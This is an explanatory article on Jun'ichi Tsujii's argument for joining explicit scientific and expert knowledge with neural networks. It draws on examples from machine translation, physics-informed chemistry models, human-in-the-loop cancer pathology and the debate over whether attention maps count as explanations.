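# Jun'ichi Tsujii on trustworthy AI and joining knowledge with neural networks

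## Who Tsujii is, and the two kinds of AI he wants to join

Jun'ichi Tsujii (born 1949) is a Japanese computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the use of computers to process human language. He was the founding director of the Artificial Intelligence Research Center (AIRC) at AIST, one of Japan's national research institutes. In talks, and in yearly essays for the YEAR BOOK of the patent information organisation Japio, he has argued that AI trained only on data does not deserve trust in medicine and similar fields. He wants developers to join this kind of AI to explicit knowledge, which people have stated and can check, such as a scientific law, a medical guideline or a rule of grammar. He also wants people to be able to see what the AI's judgements are based on.

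Tsujii spent decades putting explicit knowledge into machines by hand, so he knows how badly that can go.

### A career between rules and data

Tsujii's doctoral work at Kyoto University was on question answering, according to the Association for Computational Linguistics' notice of his Lifetime Achievement Award (ACL, 2021). He thought then that a large collection of text could itself serve as a knowledge base. In his award paper, *Natural Language Processing and Computational Linguistics* (2021), he calls this idea naive. The text collections, storage and basic language software it needed did not exist yet. He also came to feel that the target was ill-defined, because what people know about the world differs from one person to the next.

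So he turned to machine translation, under his mentor Makoto Nagao. The commercial translation programs of the day had accumulated so much ad hoc code over the years that they were too convoluted to change. Nagao's MU project (1982 to 1986) instead used a design taken from linguistics. The program analysed the source sentence using the grammar of its language, converted the resulting structure into one for the target language, and generated a sentence from that. In the middle step, the program built the translation of each phrase from the translations of its parts, following instructions in the dictionary entry for the phrase's main word. Within four years the team had working systems for translating English to Japanese and Japanese to English, and several commercial systems in Japan adopted this design.

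Tsujii became a professor at Manchester in 1988 and at the University of Tokyo in 1995, and moved to Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing in 2011, according to a brochure from AIRC (2017). In Tokyo his team built Enju, a parser, which is a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Enju used a detailed formal grammar, but applying it directly was far too slow and left far too many possible readings. The team therefore used probabilities to make most of the choices. One stage picked the most likely grammatical category for each word, a second threw out sequences that could never form a sentence, and only the last applied the full grammar. Enju thus combined explicit knowledge with statistics long before Tsujii began to call for hybrids in general.

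From the early 2000s the Tokyo team and a team in Manchester worked on text mining for biomedicine, which meant extracting facts from published papers, such as which protein acts on which. Tsujii chose the field partly because it avoided the old difficulty. Biologists largely agree on what counts as knowledge in their subject and had already written much of it down in databases and formal classifications. For the GENIA corpus, the two teams marked up 2,000 abstracts, once for grammar and once for the biological entities and events that specialists cared about.

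AIST set up AIRC on 1 May 2015 with Tsujii as director. It was the first of three national AI centres; the research institutes RIKEN and NICT set up the others in 2016 and 2017. AIRC started with 77 people and had 461 by January 2018, according to Tsujii's slides *AI Collaborating with Humans in the Real World* (2018). Tsujii signed his 2022 essay as director of AIRC but his 2023 essay only as an AIST Fellow, so the handover came between the two. The programme of AIRC's international symposium, *令和5年度 人工知能研究センター 国際シンポジウム* (2024), lists Yasuhiro Katagiri as director.

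### Translation by rule and translation by example

Tsujii uses translation to illustrate the two traditions in the 2022 essay *科学・工学と人工知能技術の融合を目指して* ("Towards Integration of Science and Technology with AI Systems").

In the older, rule-based tradition, people work out and write down which grammatical structures and idioms in one language correspond to which in another. This is difficult for words like the Japanese *asobu*, whose core meaning is to spend time without doing anything particularly useful. Depending on context, the right English may be "play", "have fun", "spend time" or "hang around". A program needs the surrounding text to choose, and often information about what the speaker and listener already know. A method that builds translations upward from small units lacks this context because it lies outside the unit being translated. Rule-writers added conditions to compensate, and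 the rules became enormously complicated. Tsujii concludes that nobody could build a system fit for wide practical use in this way. This is a harsh judgment, since the tradition included his own work and companies did take up the MU design.

The newer tradition uses neural networks. A neural network is a large set of simple arithmetic units linked by numerical weights, and training adjusts the weights step by step until the network's outputs come close to the correct ones. End-to-end learning means training one such model on pairs of inputs and correct outputs, without anyone writing down the rules that link them. For translation, one "end" is the English sentence and the other is its Japanese translation. Given enough pairs, the network learns the relation between them. The same method works for photographs and the names of the animals in them, or for test results and diagnoses. With end-to-end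 learning, programmers no longer have to write rules for telling a cat from a dog, which they once tried to do and which is close to impossible.

A neural network is a black box, a system whose grounds for a judgement people cannot see or understand from outside. What it has learned is stored in its weights, and no single weight means anything to a reader. Tsujii gives the example of translation, where the output reads naturally but may add or leave out information. A developer who spots such an error cannot easily change the system to prevent it from recurring, and a user cannot tell which part of the translation came from which part of the source. Tsujii calls the missing property traceability, the ability to follow an output back to the part of the input, or the training data, that produced it.

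He also worries that the network may have learned to rely on an accidental feature of its training data, and nobody looking from outside can rule this out. Another worry is that the world that produced the data may change. For example, models that forecast COVID-19 infections from past figures stopped working when new variants of the virus arrived.

A system made of explicit rules can also be opaque, because a person can read every rule and still have no idea what ten thousand of them will do together. The programs that the MU project set out to replace consisted entirely of instructions people had written, yet they were beyond repair. For Tsujii's purpose, explicit knowledge has to be organised as well as written down, and in his experience that organisation came from science.

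### The diagnosis of 2021

In his award paper, Tsujii distinguishes natural language processing (NLP), which is engineering, from computational linguistics (CL), which he defines narrowly as the formal description of the rules that languages follow. Most of the paper is a history of what each field contributed to the other. In the last section, he warns that work built on large language models (neural networks trained to predict how a text continues) is drifting away from every other discipline that studies language, and that researchers find it hard to analyse what goes wrong inside the models because they are black boxes. He closes with "It is the time to re-connect NLP and CL."

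A year later Tsujii generalised the point. He writes that there had always been a gap between the science of translation, which tries to explain how translating works, and the engineering of translation systems. With end-to-end learning, engineers succeeded in building the systems by dropping the science. He sees the same split wherever current AI does well, for example in image recognition and diagnosis from test data, where engineers have succeeded by giving up on a scientific understanding of what their systems do.

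Despite that success, Tsujii fears a repeat of the first translation systems, whose developers could raise overall performance by tinkering but never got to the real difficulties. His evidence comes from parsing. Researchers scored parsers by the share of word-to-word links they got right, and the scores kept rising. But most links join neighbouring words and are trivial. Sentences with every link correct remained very rare, and the remaining errors tended to change the meaning, such as attaching a prepositional phrase to the wrong word. In "the doctor treated the patient with antibodies", a parser can get nearly every link right and still be wrong about whether the antibodies were the treatment.

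This is a good argument about scores but a weaker one about neural networks, because the error analysis Tsujii cites dates from 2009 and concerns the parsers of that time. He presents the parallel as a fear and offers no comparable analysis of a neural system.

His own biomedical work also points partly the other way. The teams began by parsing the papers with Enju and writing patterns to extract events from the parsed sentences. This worked reasonably well at first, but the patterns became clumsy and convoluted, as translation rules had. They switched to a statistical model that weighed many cues at once, and later work in the group used BioBERT, a language model for biomedical text, in which any grammar is implicit. Tsujii admits that linguistic structure mattered less than he had expected. He thinks it matters again when a system has to combine findings from many papers, because papers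 contradict each other and the grammar around a claim shows whether its authors are asserting it or speculating.

Tsujii calls neural networks a paradigm shift and does not want to return to the old methods. He expects neural networks to make it much easier to combine language with images and knowledge bases, now that all of these share one technical foundation. He also criticizes linguists for treating language as a closed system.

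### Explicit and tacit knowledge

In a 2019 talk, *AI and the Future of Society*, Tsujii describes human intelligence as a combination of explicit knowledge and tacit knowledge, the skill that experts have but cannot fully put into words. He contrasts it with AI that consists of models of big data. A person observes very little of the world, but inherits through education the system of knowledge that humanity has built up over its history, and gains tacit knowledge on the job. A machine-learning system gets a vast amount of raw observation without inheriting that system of knowledge.

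Tsujii notes that nobody knows quite how tacit and explicit knowledge work together in a human head, or how what a network has learned contributes to an intelligent judgement. The channel between people and machines is also narrow. People had to write out their expertise as rules during the AI boom of the 1980s, and now they have to label data. In the other direction, the network is a black box, so people can't see how it reached its output. Tsujii sees explainable AI, meaning methods that show people why a model gave its output, as a way to widen the channel so that people can relate what the model has learned to what they already know.

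The 2022 essay has what may be his best argument for explicit knowledge. Tsujii says that a system that learns diagnosis purely by induction from the records of several million patients will beat any doctor. But medical scientists first had to decide, over a long history, which tests were worth running and which illnesses to count as one disease. They sometimes split a disease in two when they found different mechanisms behind the same symptoms. Without their work there would be no pairs of test results and diagnoses to learn from, so it is never quite accurate to call such a system "trained only on data." A sceptic could ask why anyone should add the science again if the data already reflect it. Tsujii's reply would have to be his argument about COVID, that the data reflect the science of the conditions under which people collected them, and those conditions change.

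Experts do not always reason from stated rules. The biologists Tsujii worked with would infer that a protein takes part in some process because another protein with a similar three-dimensional shape does. Papers rarely mention such similarities, so a language model trained on papers would miss them, and the formal classifications are too coarse to capture them. Tsujii suggests that AI should also draw on databases of protein structures.

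### AIRC's programme, and others in Japan with similar aims

AIRC based its programme on this contrast. Its *Overview of Center* lists three concepts: "AI that can be embedded in the real world", AI that works on problems with people, and "AI that can explain things".

"Real world" here means factories, hospitals and care homes, as opposed to the internet. Tsujii observes that an internet company can release a beta version and improve it as complaints come in, whereas AI for the real world needs a reliability check before anyone uses it. *Real-world AI* (2019), a set of slides in Japanese, gives an example of cooperation. In 2014 an audience of 1,300 took part in an evacuation drill during a concert at the New National Theatre in Tokyo. Researchers analysed how people had moved, and for a second drill in 2017 the organisers kept the doors open and steered people away from the front exits.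 The second crowd was about 8% smaller and got out in 35% less time, though two drills with different audiences cannot show how much of the gain came from these changes. AIRC calls the larger ambition coevolutionary AI, meaning systems and experts that improve each other by working together.

Tsujii also discusses AI for science. He describes a robot that cultures cells, observes them through a microscope and adjusts the conditions as it goes, using the research literature for hints about what to try. The general formula in his talks is simulation plus machine learning plus knowledge.

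In March 2020 the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public funding body, published a similar proposal, *第4世代AIの研究開発*, for a "fourth generation" of AI that would combine deep learning (learning with many-layered neural networks) with symbolic reasoning. It lists three limits of deep learning: it needs a lot of data and computing power, it fails outside the range of its training data, and it is weak at understanding meaning and giving explanations. Its remedy is to combine fast, intuitive processing with slow, deliberate reasoning, a distinction borrowed from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Tsujii was one of the 28 experts JST interviewed, so the proposal's overlap with his views should not count as independent support for them.

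Katsumi Inoue of the National Institute of Informatics, who approaches the problem through logic, also thinks that AI will become trustworthy only when researchers reunite reasoning with machine learning, Sato (2024) reports in a profile. Inoue rewrites logical formulas as matrices and tensors (arrays of numbers), so that a computer can solve reasoning problems with the same kind of arithmetic as neural networks. In a 2023 competition on object recognition for self-driving cars, the outputs had to obey stated logical constraints, and his team came first in one of the two divisions and third in the other. Such constraints are explicit knowledge, stated far more neatly than anything a doctor or a translator could supply.

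Tsujii himself proposes three approaches. The first is to build scientific knowledge into the design of the neural network, as AIRC researchers did to predict the properties of polymers. The second is to work out explanations with human experts, as in a project on cancer pathology. The third is to pair a language model with a store of checked knowledge and draw answers from that store, to guard against hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements.

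## Building scientific knowledge into the network

Tsujii's first proposal starts from the idea that data come from some underlying mechanism. He argues in his 2022 essay that observations are the visible result of this mechanism, and that what a network has learned from them remains useful until the mechanism changes and the old data lose their value.

Tsujii's example is the COVID-19 forecasts that failed once new variants arrived. He gives no numbers and cites no forecasting study, so this is more an illustration than evidence. Even with a better understanding of epidemics, nobody could have predicted what the next variant would be like. But a model of how infection spreads has a separate number for how easily one person infects another, so a forecaster at least knows what to measure again.

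Human behaviour changes, as viruses do. Fukushima (2022), in *AI・シミュレーション融合研究の展望と戦略*, JST slides on combining AI with simulation, notes that individual behaviour adds up to movements in society, which then alter how individuals behave. A pattern found in one period's data will therefore gradually stop holding in the next. Fukushima proposes simulating the individuals and using machine learning to fit the simulation to real conditions and speed it up.

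Tsujii explains this in terms of induction and deduction. Induction infers a general rule from particular cases, and he regards current AI as a typical example of it. Deduction works out what a general rule implies for a particular case. Induction is good at predicting within the range of the training data (interpolation) but bad at predicting outside it (extrapolation), where data are sparse or absent. Science looks for laws that hold under many different conditions, so deduction from those laws can make predictions beyond that range. But Tsujii thinks deduction is not enough on its own either, because scientists in most fields understand the mechanism only in part, so he calls for joining the two.

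An example (not Tsujii's own) shows the difference. Suppose someone has timed falling stones for up to 2 seconds, in which a stone drops 19.6 metres, and wants to predict how far one will fall in 4 seconds. A predictor that copies the nearest observation gives 19.6 metres. A predictor built on the law d = gt²/2, with g = 9.8 m/s², gives 78.4 metres, which is right if air resistance is negligible. On the Moon, where g is 1.62 m/s², the right answer is 13.0 metres. Both predictors get this wrong until someone corrects them, but only the law shows that g is the value to change.

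A better learner than the copying predictor might fit the curve d = at² to the same observations, find that a is 4.9, and also arrive at 78.4 metres. But nothing in the fit would identify 4.9 as half the strength of the Earth's gravity, so the learner's predictions would also be wrong on the Moon. A learner with no theory can extrapolate well if it happens on the right kind of curve, but coping with a changed mechanism requires someone to know what the numbers stand for.

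### The quantum deep field study

Tsujii's main evidence comes from chemistry. In *Quantum deep field* (2020), Masashi Tsubaki of AIRC and Teruyasu Mizoguchi of the University of Tokyo predicted the atomisation energy of molecules, which is the energy needed to split a molecule into separate atoms. They used QM9, a public collection of about 130,000 small organic molecules. They took the roughly 15,000 molecules with up to 14 atoms for training, setting aside a fifth of these for tuning and testing. They then tested the trained networks on the remaining 115,000 or so molecules, which have 15 atoms or more.

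The plain network was a graph neural network that predicted energy from structure. It held a list of numbers for each atom, repeatedly updated each list using the lists of the other atoms, and then turned the lists into an energy. A chemist would not recognise any of the intermediate steps.

The quantum deep field network has to pass through quantities from density functional theory, a standard method in quantum chemistry that calculates a molecule's energy from the way its electrons are spread out in space. It starts from atomic orbitals φ, which are formulas for the electron waves around single atoms, and adds them up into orbitals ψ for the whole molecule:

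ψₙ(r) = Σᵢ cₙᵢ φᵢ(r − Rᵢ)

Here r is a point in space, Rᵢ is the position of the atom that orbital i belongs to, and training sets the weights c. Chemists have used this sum since the 1920s. A neural network F then estimates the energy from the orbitals, E′ = F[ψ], and training reduces the squared difference between E′ and the correct energy E.

That is not enough, because a flexible network can learn to produce the right energy from meaningless orbitals. Tsubaki and Mizoguchi therefore added a constraint. The orbitals imply an electron density:

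ρ(r) = Σₙ |ψₙ(r)|²

According to the Hohenberg–Kohn theorem, a basic result of the theory, the density determines the potential, which describes the pull of the atomic nuclei on the electrons. So another neural network, H, has to recover the potential from the density, V′(r) = H(ρ(r)). Its target is a simplified potential that anyone can calculate from the positions of the atoms and their nuclear charges Z:

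V(r) = −Σₘ Zₘ exp(−|r − Rₘ|²)

Training alternates between reducing the error in the energy and reducing the error in the potential, and both steps adjust the same orbitals. Calling this "deduction" is generous, because although the theory determines which quantities the network must compute and how some of them are related, the network still learns the links from ψ to E and from ρ to V from data.

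On small molecules, the plain network had an average error of 1.58 kcal/mol and the quantum deep field had one of 1.21. Chemists usually aim for an error of 1 kcal/mol. On the larger molecules, the quantum deep field's error was about 3.0 kcal/mol, while the plain network could not maintain its accuracy as the molecules grew. The paper plots the plain network's result as a curve without giving a number. In a companion paper, *On the equivalence of molecular graph convolution and molecular wave function* (2020), Tsubaki and Mizoguchi found the same pattern for two other energy properties.

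So the network with physics built in extrapolated better, although its own error more than doubled. The comparison cannot show which piece of physics helped, because the two networks differ in several ways. For a water molecule, the plain network adds up three terms, one per atom, whereas the standard set of orbitals has more than thirty. The quantum deep field also omits the repeated nonlinear updates and has the constraint on the potential.

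Tsujii describes the larger molecules as 高分子, the ordinary Japanese word for polymers, which are long chains that often contain thousands of atoms. But the largest molecule in QM9 has 29 atoms, and Tsubaki and Mizoguchi mention polymers only as something to try in future. Tsujii also writes that researchers had measured the properties in the training data, but they had calculated them with density functional theory. In *Development and validation of quantum physics and chemistry-interpretable deep learning methods*, a final report on the grant behind the work, Tsubaki (2023) puts the error against real experiments at 2 to 5 kcal/mol, the sum of the network's error against theory (1 to 3) and the theory's own error against experiment (1 to 2).

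In the later paper *Quantum Deep Descriptor* (2021), Tsubaki and Mizoguchi used what the network had learned about small molecules to help predict other properties of polymers, such as how well they store electrical energy. This is transfer learning, in which what a network learned from one task helps it learn another. It differs from what Tsujii's essay describes, in which a network trained on small molecules predicts the same property for polymers.

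### Models that help scientists understand

Tsujii is interested in understanding as well as accuracy. In his 2019 slides, he separates models that people use to make decisions from models that people build to understand something. He calls work on the second kind "Science 5.0" and hopes to see it applied to climate change, new materials, and the combined study of genomes and disease. He also wants to use machine learning because he expects the simulations and the knowledge to be incomplete.

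His slides include a 2018 AIRC network that predicted the properties of compounds almost as accurately as theoretical calculation and about 10,000 times faster. Researchers could inspect the curve it had learned for the bond between a carbon and an oxygen atom. The curve was steep, as it should be for a strong double bond.

The quantum deep field allows a similar check. It was not trained on electron densities, yet the densities it predicted along the carbon–carbon bonds of ethane and benzene had the same double peak as the theoretical ones. It predicted 3.87 electrons around each carbon atom in ethane, compared with 4.05 from theory. Tsubaki and Mizoguchi attribute its errors close to the nucleus to the simplified potential. *New Deep Learning Technology Based on Quantum Physics Theory and Wave Function* (Tsubaki, 2020) presents the ability to make such checks as the main advance, since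 it lets researchers verify a prediction instead of just accepting it.

That seems fair, but in both examples the network recovered something chemists already knew. This gives them a reason to trust the network, though it is not yet a discovery.

### The objection from scale

The best-known argument against building knowledge in comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He sees a pattern across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build in what they know about a problem, and this helps for a while. Then progress stalls, and a general method that uses far more computing power overtakes their approach. In chess, massive search beat programs that drew on human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, and statistical methods won in speech recognition. Sutton even lists symmetries among the things that researchers should leave a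 system to find for itself.

Tsujii's own career could be another example, since neural translation overtook the rules he and others had written. But the knowledge in Sutton's examples differs somewhat from the kind Tsujii has in mind. The chess and Go programs had the exact rules of the game built in, and their developers threw out human advice on how to play well. The Hohenberg–Kohn theorem is more like a rule of the game. A Go program can also generate as much data as its owners can pay for by playing itself, whereas nobody can generate unlimited data on patients or epidemics.

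Chemistry now offers a more direct test. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a network that takes the elements and positions of a group of atoms and predicts their energy and the forces on them. Developers often build physical laws into these networks. One is rotational symmetry, which means that rotating a molecule does not change its energy. Another is energy conservation, which developers guarantee by having the network predict an energy V and deriving the force on each atom from its slope, f = −∂V/∂r. Predicting the forces directly is two to three times faster but does not guarantee that energy is conserved.

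Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, trained networks without built-in rotational symmetry on large datasets. On a benchmark for finding stable crystals, their network of 730 million weights scored 0.924, against 0.925 for the best rival with the symmetry built in. It also had the lowest error on a measure based on crystal vibrations. On a set of molecular benchmarks, a smaller version had the lowest energy errors on all seven parts and the lowest force errors on five. The networks needed more passes through the data because they had to learn the symmetry from examples, but each prediction took little compute.

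This supports Sutton's argument, with some qualifications. Bigi and colleagues restored some of the symmetry for the crystal benchmark by averaging predictions over many rotations. They also kept other constraints, which they explain are hard to learn from data. A network would need roughly 20,000 rotated copies of a typical atomic environment to learn rotational symmetry, and a large dataset can more or less supply that. It would need every ordering of perhaps 30 neighbours, or about 10³² copies, to learn that the order in which the atoms are listed makes no difference. Nearly all developers build that into the network. Energy conservation is also hard to learn. Networks that predicted forces directly often did worse in practice than their test scores suggested, especially on vibrations. Bigi and colleagues recommend direct forces mainly for the early stage of training.

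Whether to build rotational symmetry into the network remains an open question. According to the review *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026), doing so helps most when data are scarce, but much of the efficiency gain often disappears once researchers account for the extra weights it adds.

### Outside the training range

Tsujii's claim is about extrapolation, and most of these benchmarks provide little evidence about that. The review *Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation of Chemistry and Materials* (2025) notes that tests on unfamiliar materials have mainly used crystals whose structures resemble those in a standard database. *MLIP Arena* (2025), a benchmark project, measured how surprising each test structure was, given a network's training data. Networks that predicted forces directly tended to violate energy conservation more as the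 structures became more surprising, while networks that derived forces from an energy showed little sign of this. More training may not fully solve the problem. *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* (2026) argues mathematically that training a network to match energies and forces does not rule out wrong results when researchers use it to simulate moving atoms.

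Eberhard, Kainz and colleagues (2026) ran the closest modern counterpart to the quantum deep field test in *Physics-Aligned Electronic Ground-State Learning Improves Generalization*. Their networks predict either the density matrix, which encodes where the electrons are, or the Hamiltonian, from which the theory derives the orbitals. A single computationally demanding step of conventional calculation then gives the energy. They trained the networks on molecules with up to 150 electrons and tested them on molecules with up to 660. The average energy error was about 0.13 kcal/mol for the best density-matrix network and 0.35 kcal/mol for the best Hamiltonian network, 14 and 5 times lower than for the best network trained to predict energy directly.

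This is much stronger support for Tsujii than the study he cites. The direct networks still did better on forces when they were trained on forces, and they took less computation to run. But they were not large-scale networks like Bigi and colleagues' network, so more data might still close the gap.

The study also shows that having a network predict an intermediate quantity from physics can make its results much worse. Earlier networks predicted the same intermediate quantities, but their developers measured the errors in a way that matched the physics badly. When Eberhard and colleagues ran that approach on the same test, its energy errors were roughly 250 and 1,000 times larger than those of their own networks, and much larger than those of direct prediction. Part of the improvement in their networks came from enforcing a law exactly. In suitable coordinates, a valid density matrix P satisfies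 P² = P, and their networks can produce only matrices that do.

Two further results are relevant to trust. A correct solution has to satisfy the equations of the theory, so the researchers could measure how far each prediction was from satisfying them and reject the worst. Rejecting fewer than 0.4% of predictions reduced the average error to about 0.04 kcal/mol. They also adapted their networks to molecules in the middle of chemical reactions without supplying any correct answers, using only the requirement that predictions satisfy the equations. The error on the predictions they accepted was below 0.5 kcal/mol. This adaptation is the closest example in this literature to changing g for the Moon, although the underlying physics stayed the same and only the kind of molecule changed.

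Tsujii's side can also reply to Sutton that the large unconstrained networks get their physics from their training data, which consists of energies and forces that researchers have calculated from quantum mechanics. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that scale makes science unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the science has to be built into the network, which is what Tsujii proposes. Because the data is calculated, both sides are also mostly measuring agreement with a theory that has its own errors.

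The choice between the two routes may depend on computing time. The time for a reference calculation grows with the third or fourth power of a molecule's size, so a molecule four times as large takes 64 to 256 times as long. Researchers can therefore generate plenty of training data for small molecules but not for large ones, where built-in theory has its clearest advantage. Both routes are harder in medicine. Doctors have no equation that yields a diagnosis from a patient's test results, so developers can't build one into a network or use one to calculate millions of training examples.

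## Explanation and expert judgement in medicine

In Tsujii's second proposal, doctors supply the explicit knowledge. They help build the AI system and take part in each decision it supports, an arrangement engineers call human-in-the-loop.

Tsujii (2021) begins *Aiming at Human-in-the-Loop AI* by observing that people used to interpret the patterns found by big-data analysis and decide what to do, but a machine-learning system both finds the patterns and makes the decision. He accepts that decisions based on evidence are generally better than those based on assumptions, but he thinks it is a mistake to conclude that an AI trained on a huge amount of data will always judge better than a person.

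The success of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, encourages that conclusion. But everything that matters in a game of Go is on the board, while facts that matter to a patient may be missing from the data. Tsujii points out that experts looking at the same COVID-19 figures reached very different conclusions. He takes this as a sign that unrecorded factors affected the figures, in addition to changes in the virus itself.

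Go players also agree on the aim, which is to win, whereas patients want different things from a treatment. Tsujii imagines a choice in which surgery gives longer average survival than drugs but kills some patients straight away. He gives no figures, but as an illustration, suppose surgery kills 10% of patients at once and gives the rest 10 years, while drugs give everyone 7 years. Surgery has the higher mean, at 9 years. But a patient who must live 5 more years, perhaps to see a child grow up, has a 100% chance with drugs and only 90% with surgery.

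Preferences can also be less absolute. Suppose a patient counts each of the first five years as 1 and each later year as w. Surgery is then worth 0.9 × (5 + 5w) and drugs are worth 5 + 2w. These are equal when w is 0.2, so drugs are better for anyone who values a later year at less than a fifth of an early one. A system cannot determine a new patient's w from data on past patients, however much data it has.

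This argument does not require the AI to explain itself. A black box that accurately reported the survival odds for both treatments would give the patient enough information to choose. A system that outputs only "operate" is a problem because its developers have chosen the average on the patient's behalf, and nobody outside can see that they did.

### Answering for a decision

Tsujii's other reasons do depend on looking inside the network. He retells a well-known example of a network that seemed good at picking out photographs of animals but was responding to blurred backgrounds, which appeared because photographers had focused on the animals. More training photographs of cars and people against blurred backgrounds would have prevented the mistake. Testing the network on such photographs would also have exposed the mistake without anyone looking inside, but only someone who already suspected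 the blur would think of running that test.

Doctors also have to answer for what they do. In his 2022 essay, Tsujii writes that a doctor cannot adopt a system's diagnosis if it is given without grounds, especially in a difficult case or when the doctor disagrees. A doctor who blindly approves its output is not exercising responsibility in any useful sense. Tsujii concedes that human specialists are also black boxes to outsiders, but they can at least partly explain themselves when asked and describe how the choice would look to someone with other priorities.

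When a diagnosis turns out to be wrong, the fault may lie with the software company, the supplier of the training data, the business running the service or the doctor who used it. Investigators therefore need traceability to find out whether the error came from a defect in the system before training, a gap in the data or even a single bad record. Most explanation methods in medicine show which part of an image mattered, which helps the doctor much more than it helps the investigators.

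Tsujii argues that AI systems should also give grounds for their decisions in credit scoring and personnel matters. The person who receives a bad rating needs those grounds, because the rating may rest on an error in the data that only that person would spot. He still calls autonomy the greatest advantage of AI, and notes that autonomous systems often make fewer errors than people and cost less. Developers have to decide case by case which applications they can leave to the machine.

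### AIRC's pathology project

Tsujii's example of building a system with experts is a project on diagnosing cancer from pathology images, which show tissue under a microscope. Normally, experts label many images and leave the rest to the learning algorithm. But the labels are uncertain. Tsujii reports that skilled pathologists and general doctors are said to differ on 30 to 40% of images, and that specialists also differ considerably among themselves, though less than that. He cites no study for the figure. In borderline cases, pathologists often meet, tell each other which parts of the image they relied on, and agree on a diagnosis.

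The project tries to bring that conversation into the training:

1. Experts record which features of an image led them to their diagnosis, along with the diagnosis itself.
2. The developers train a model and display the features that it has learned to use.
3. Pathologists examine those features and say what they mean medically, if anything. For an unfamiliar one, the team can check it against the patients' genetic data and later health, to find out whether it is a real sign of disease or an accident of the data.
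4. The features go into an illustrated catalogue of grounds for judgement (判断根拠図鑑). The system shows the relevant entries beside each diagnosis, and the developers use the catalogue to retrain the model.

This is AIRC's coevolutionary AI in practice. The experts give the model more than labels, and they may learn of signs they had overlooked.

The second step is technically difficult because a network's features are just numbers. The survey *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images* (2023) describes one solution, tried on about 128,000 image patches of the cervix from Nagasaki University Hospital. One network converted each patch into a sequence of discrete codes and based its diagnosis on which codes were present. Another network generated a clear image of what each code represented.

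Tsujii says that working closely with pathologists produced a large improvement, but gives no figures. The closest published result, from Nagasaki University and AIRC, concerns interstitial pneumonia, a group of diseases that inflame and scar the lungs. In *MIXTURE of human expertise and deep learning*, Uegami, Bychkov and colleagues (2022) set out to detect usual interstitial pneumonia (UIP), a pattern of scarring with a poor outlook.

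The team cut digital slides into small tiles and trained a network, without labels, to turn each tile into 128 numbers so that similar tiles got similar numbers. An algorithm then sorted the tiles into 30 or 80 clusters, depending on the magnification. Two pathologists looked at 120 sample tiles from each cluster, merged clusters that showed the same finding and gave each a medical name, such as "dense fibrosis". They threw out clusters that mixed several findings. The team retrained the network to recognise the named findings, and a simpler program predicted the diagnosis from how often each finding appeared in a patient's slides.

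The team evaluated the model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient with UIP than to a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.90 on 54 validation patients and 0.86 on 51 test patients. When the team left out the pathologists' grouping, the best of seven versions had an AUC of 0.65 on the validation patients.

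That is a large gain, but it may not all come from the pathologists, because the version without their grouping also lacked the retraining that followed it. Uegami and colleagues also did not compare their model with an end-to-end network trained on the same slides, the kind of system Tsujii is arguing against. One of the two pathologists had made the original diagnoses, so the model may partly have learned his own way of reading slides. The survival figures are more reassuring because they do not depend on anyone's opinion. After five years, 55% of the patients whom the model classed as UIP were alive, against 95% of the others. All the cases came from a single institution.

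Uegami and colleagues acknowledge that their method has difficulty including findings that pathologists do not already recognise, which also limits what experts can learn from it. They did notice that dense clumps of lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, went with shorter survival in patients without UIP, a link that pathologists do not usually make. A team at RIKEN had more success by leaving experts out at first. In *がんの未知なる特徴をAIが発見* (2020), Yoichiro Yamamoto describes an AI that found features in prostate cancer images without any diagnoses attached. Those features predicted recurrence with an AUC of 0.82 at one hospital and 0.845 at others, compared with 0.744 and 0.721 for doctors using the standard grading system. So experts may be more useful for interpreting features than for choosing them in advance.

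Japan's New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO) paid for the pathology project as part of a programme on coevolutionary AI that Tsujii led. According to the final report, *人と共に進化する次世代人工知能に関する技術開発事業* (NEDO, 2025), the catalogue now exists for types of lung cancer and pathologists have begun trying it out. The researchers annotated images from more than 5,000 cases. For lung cancer, they used the labels of 18 pathologists and built two models on the assumption that an image can have more than one right answer. They also adapted MIXTURE to samples from a less invasive biopsy, and the new model was more accurate than many of the 20 leading specialists they compared it with. The report gives no accuracy figures for any of these models. A company has licensed MIXTURE and is running a beta version.

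Disagreement between experts remains a problem. Hirokazu Nosato's group at AIST, in *人工知能の応用に関する研究* (2025), notes that even a single pathologist may label the same tissue differently on different occasions. The group trains several models on different diagnostic standards and gives more weight to those it estimates to be more reliable for a given image.

### Do attention maps explain a decision?

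The explanation method that Tsujii discusses in most detail is the attention map. Many networks include an attention mechanism, which gives each part i of the input a weight αᵢ. The weights are positive and add up to 1. If hᵢ is the network's internal description of part i, the mechanism passes on the weighted sum

c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

A map of the weights over an image shows a doctor which areas the network weighted most heavily. Tsujii calls this a partial gain in transparency, and says that such maps have already revealed systems relying on areas that mean nothing to a specialist. Researchers at Chubu University, in the same NEDO programme, built a tool that lets experts correct the map. The network can then learn from the corrected version.

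In 2019, researchers disputed whether attention weights explain a network's output. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that classified texts and answered questions. They found that the weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered, such as how much the output changed when they removed a word. They could also often find a very different set of weights that left the output almost the same, which makes it hard to call either set the reason for the output.

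Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network learns its attention weights together with everything else, so changing them afterwards for one example at a time proves little. They trained complete networks to give similar outputs with different attention, and found that the resulting weights were less useful than the original ones for guiding a simpler model. They also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what someone wants from it. A doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis wants an account of what the network really did, which is the more demanding standard.

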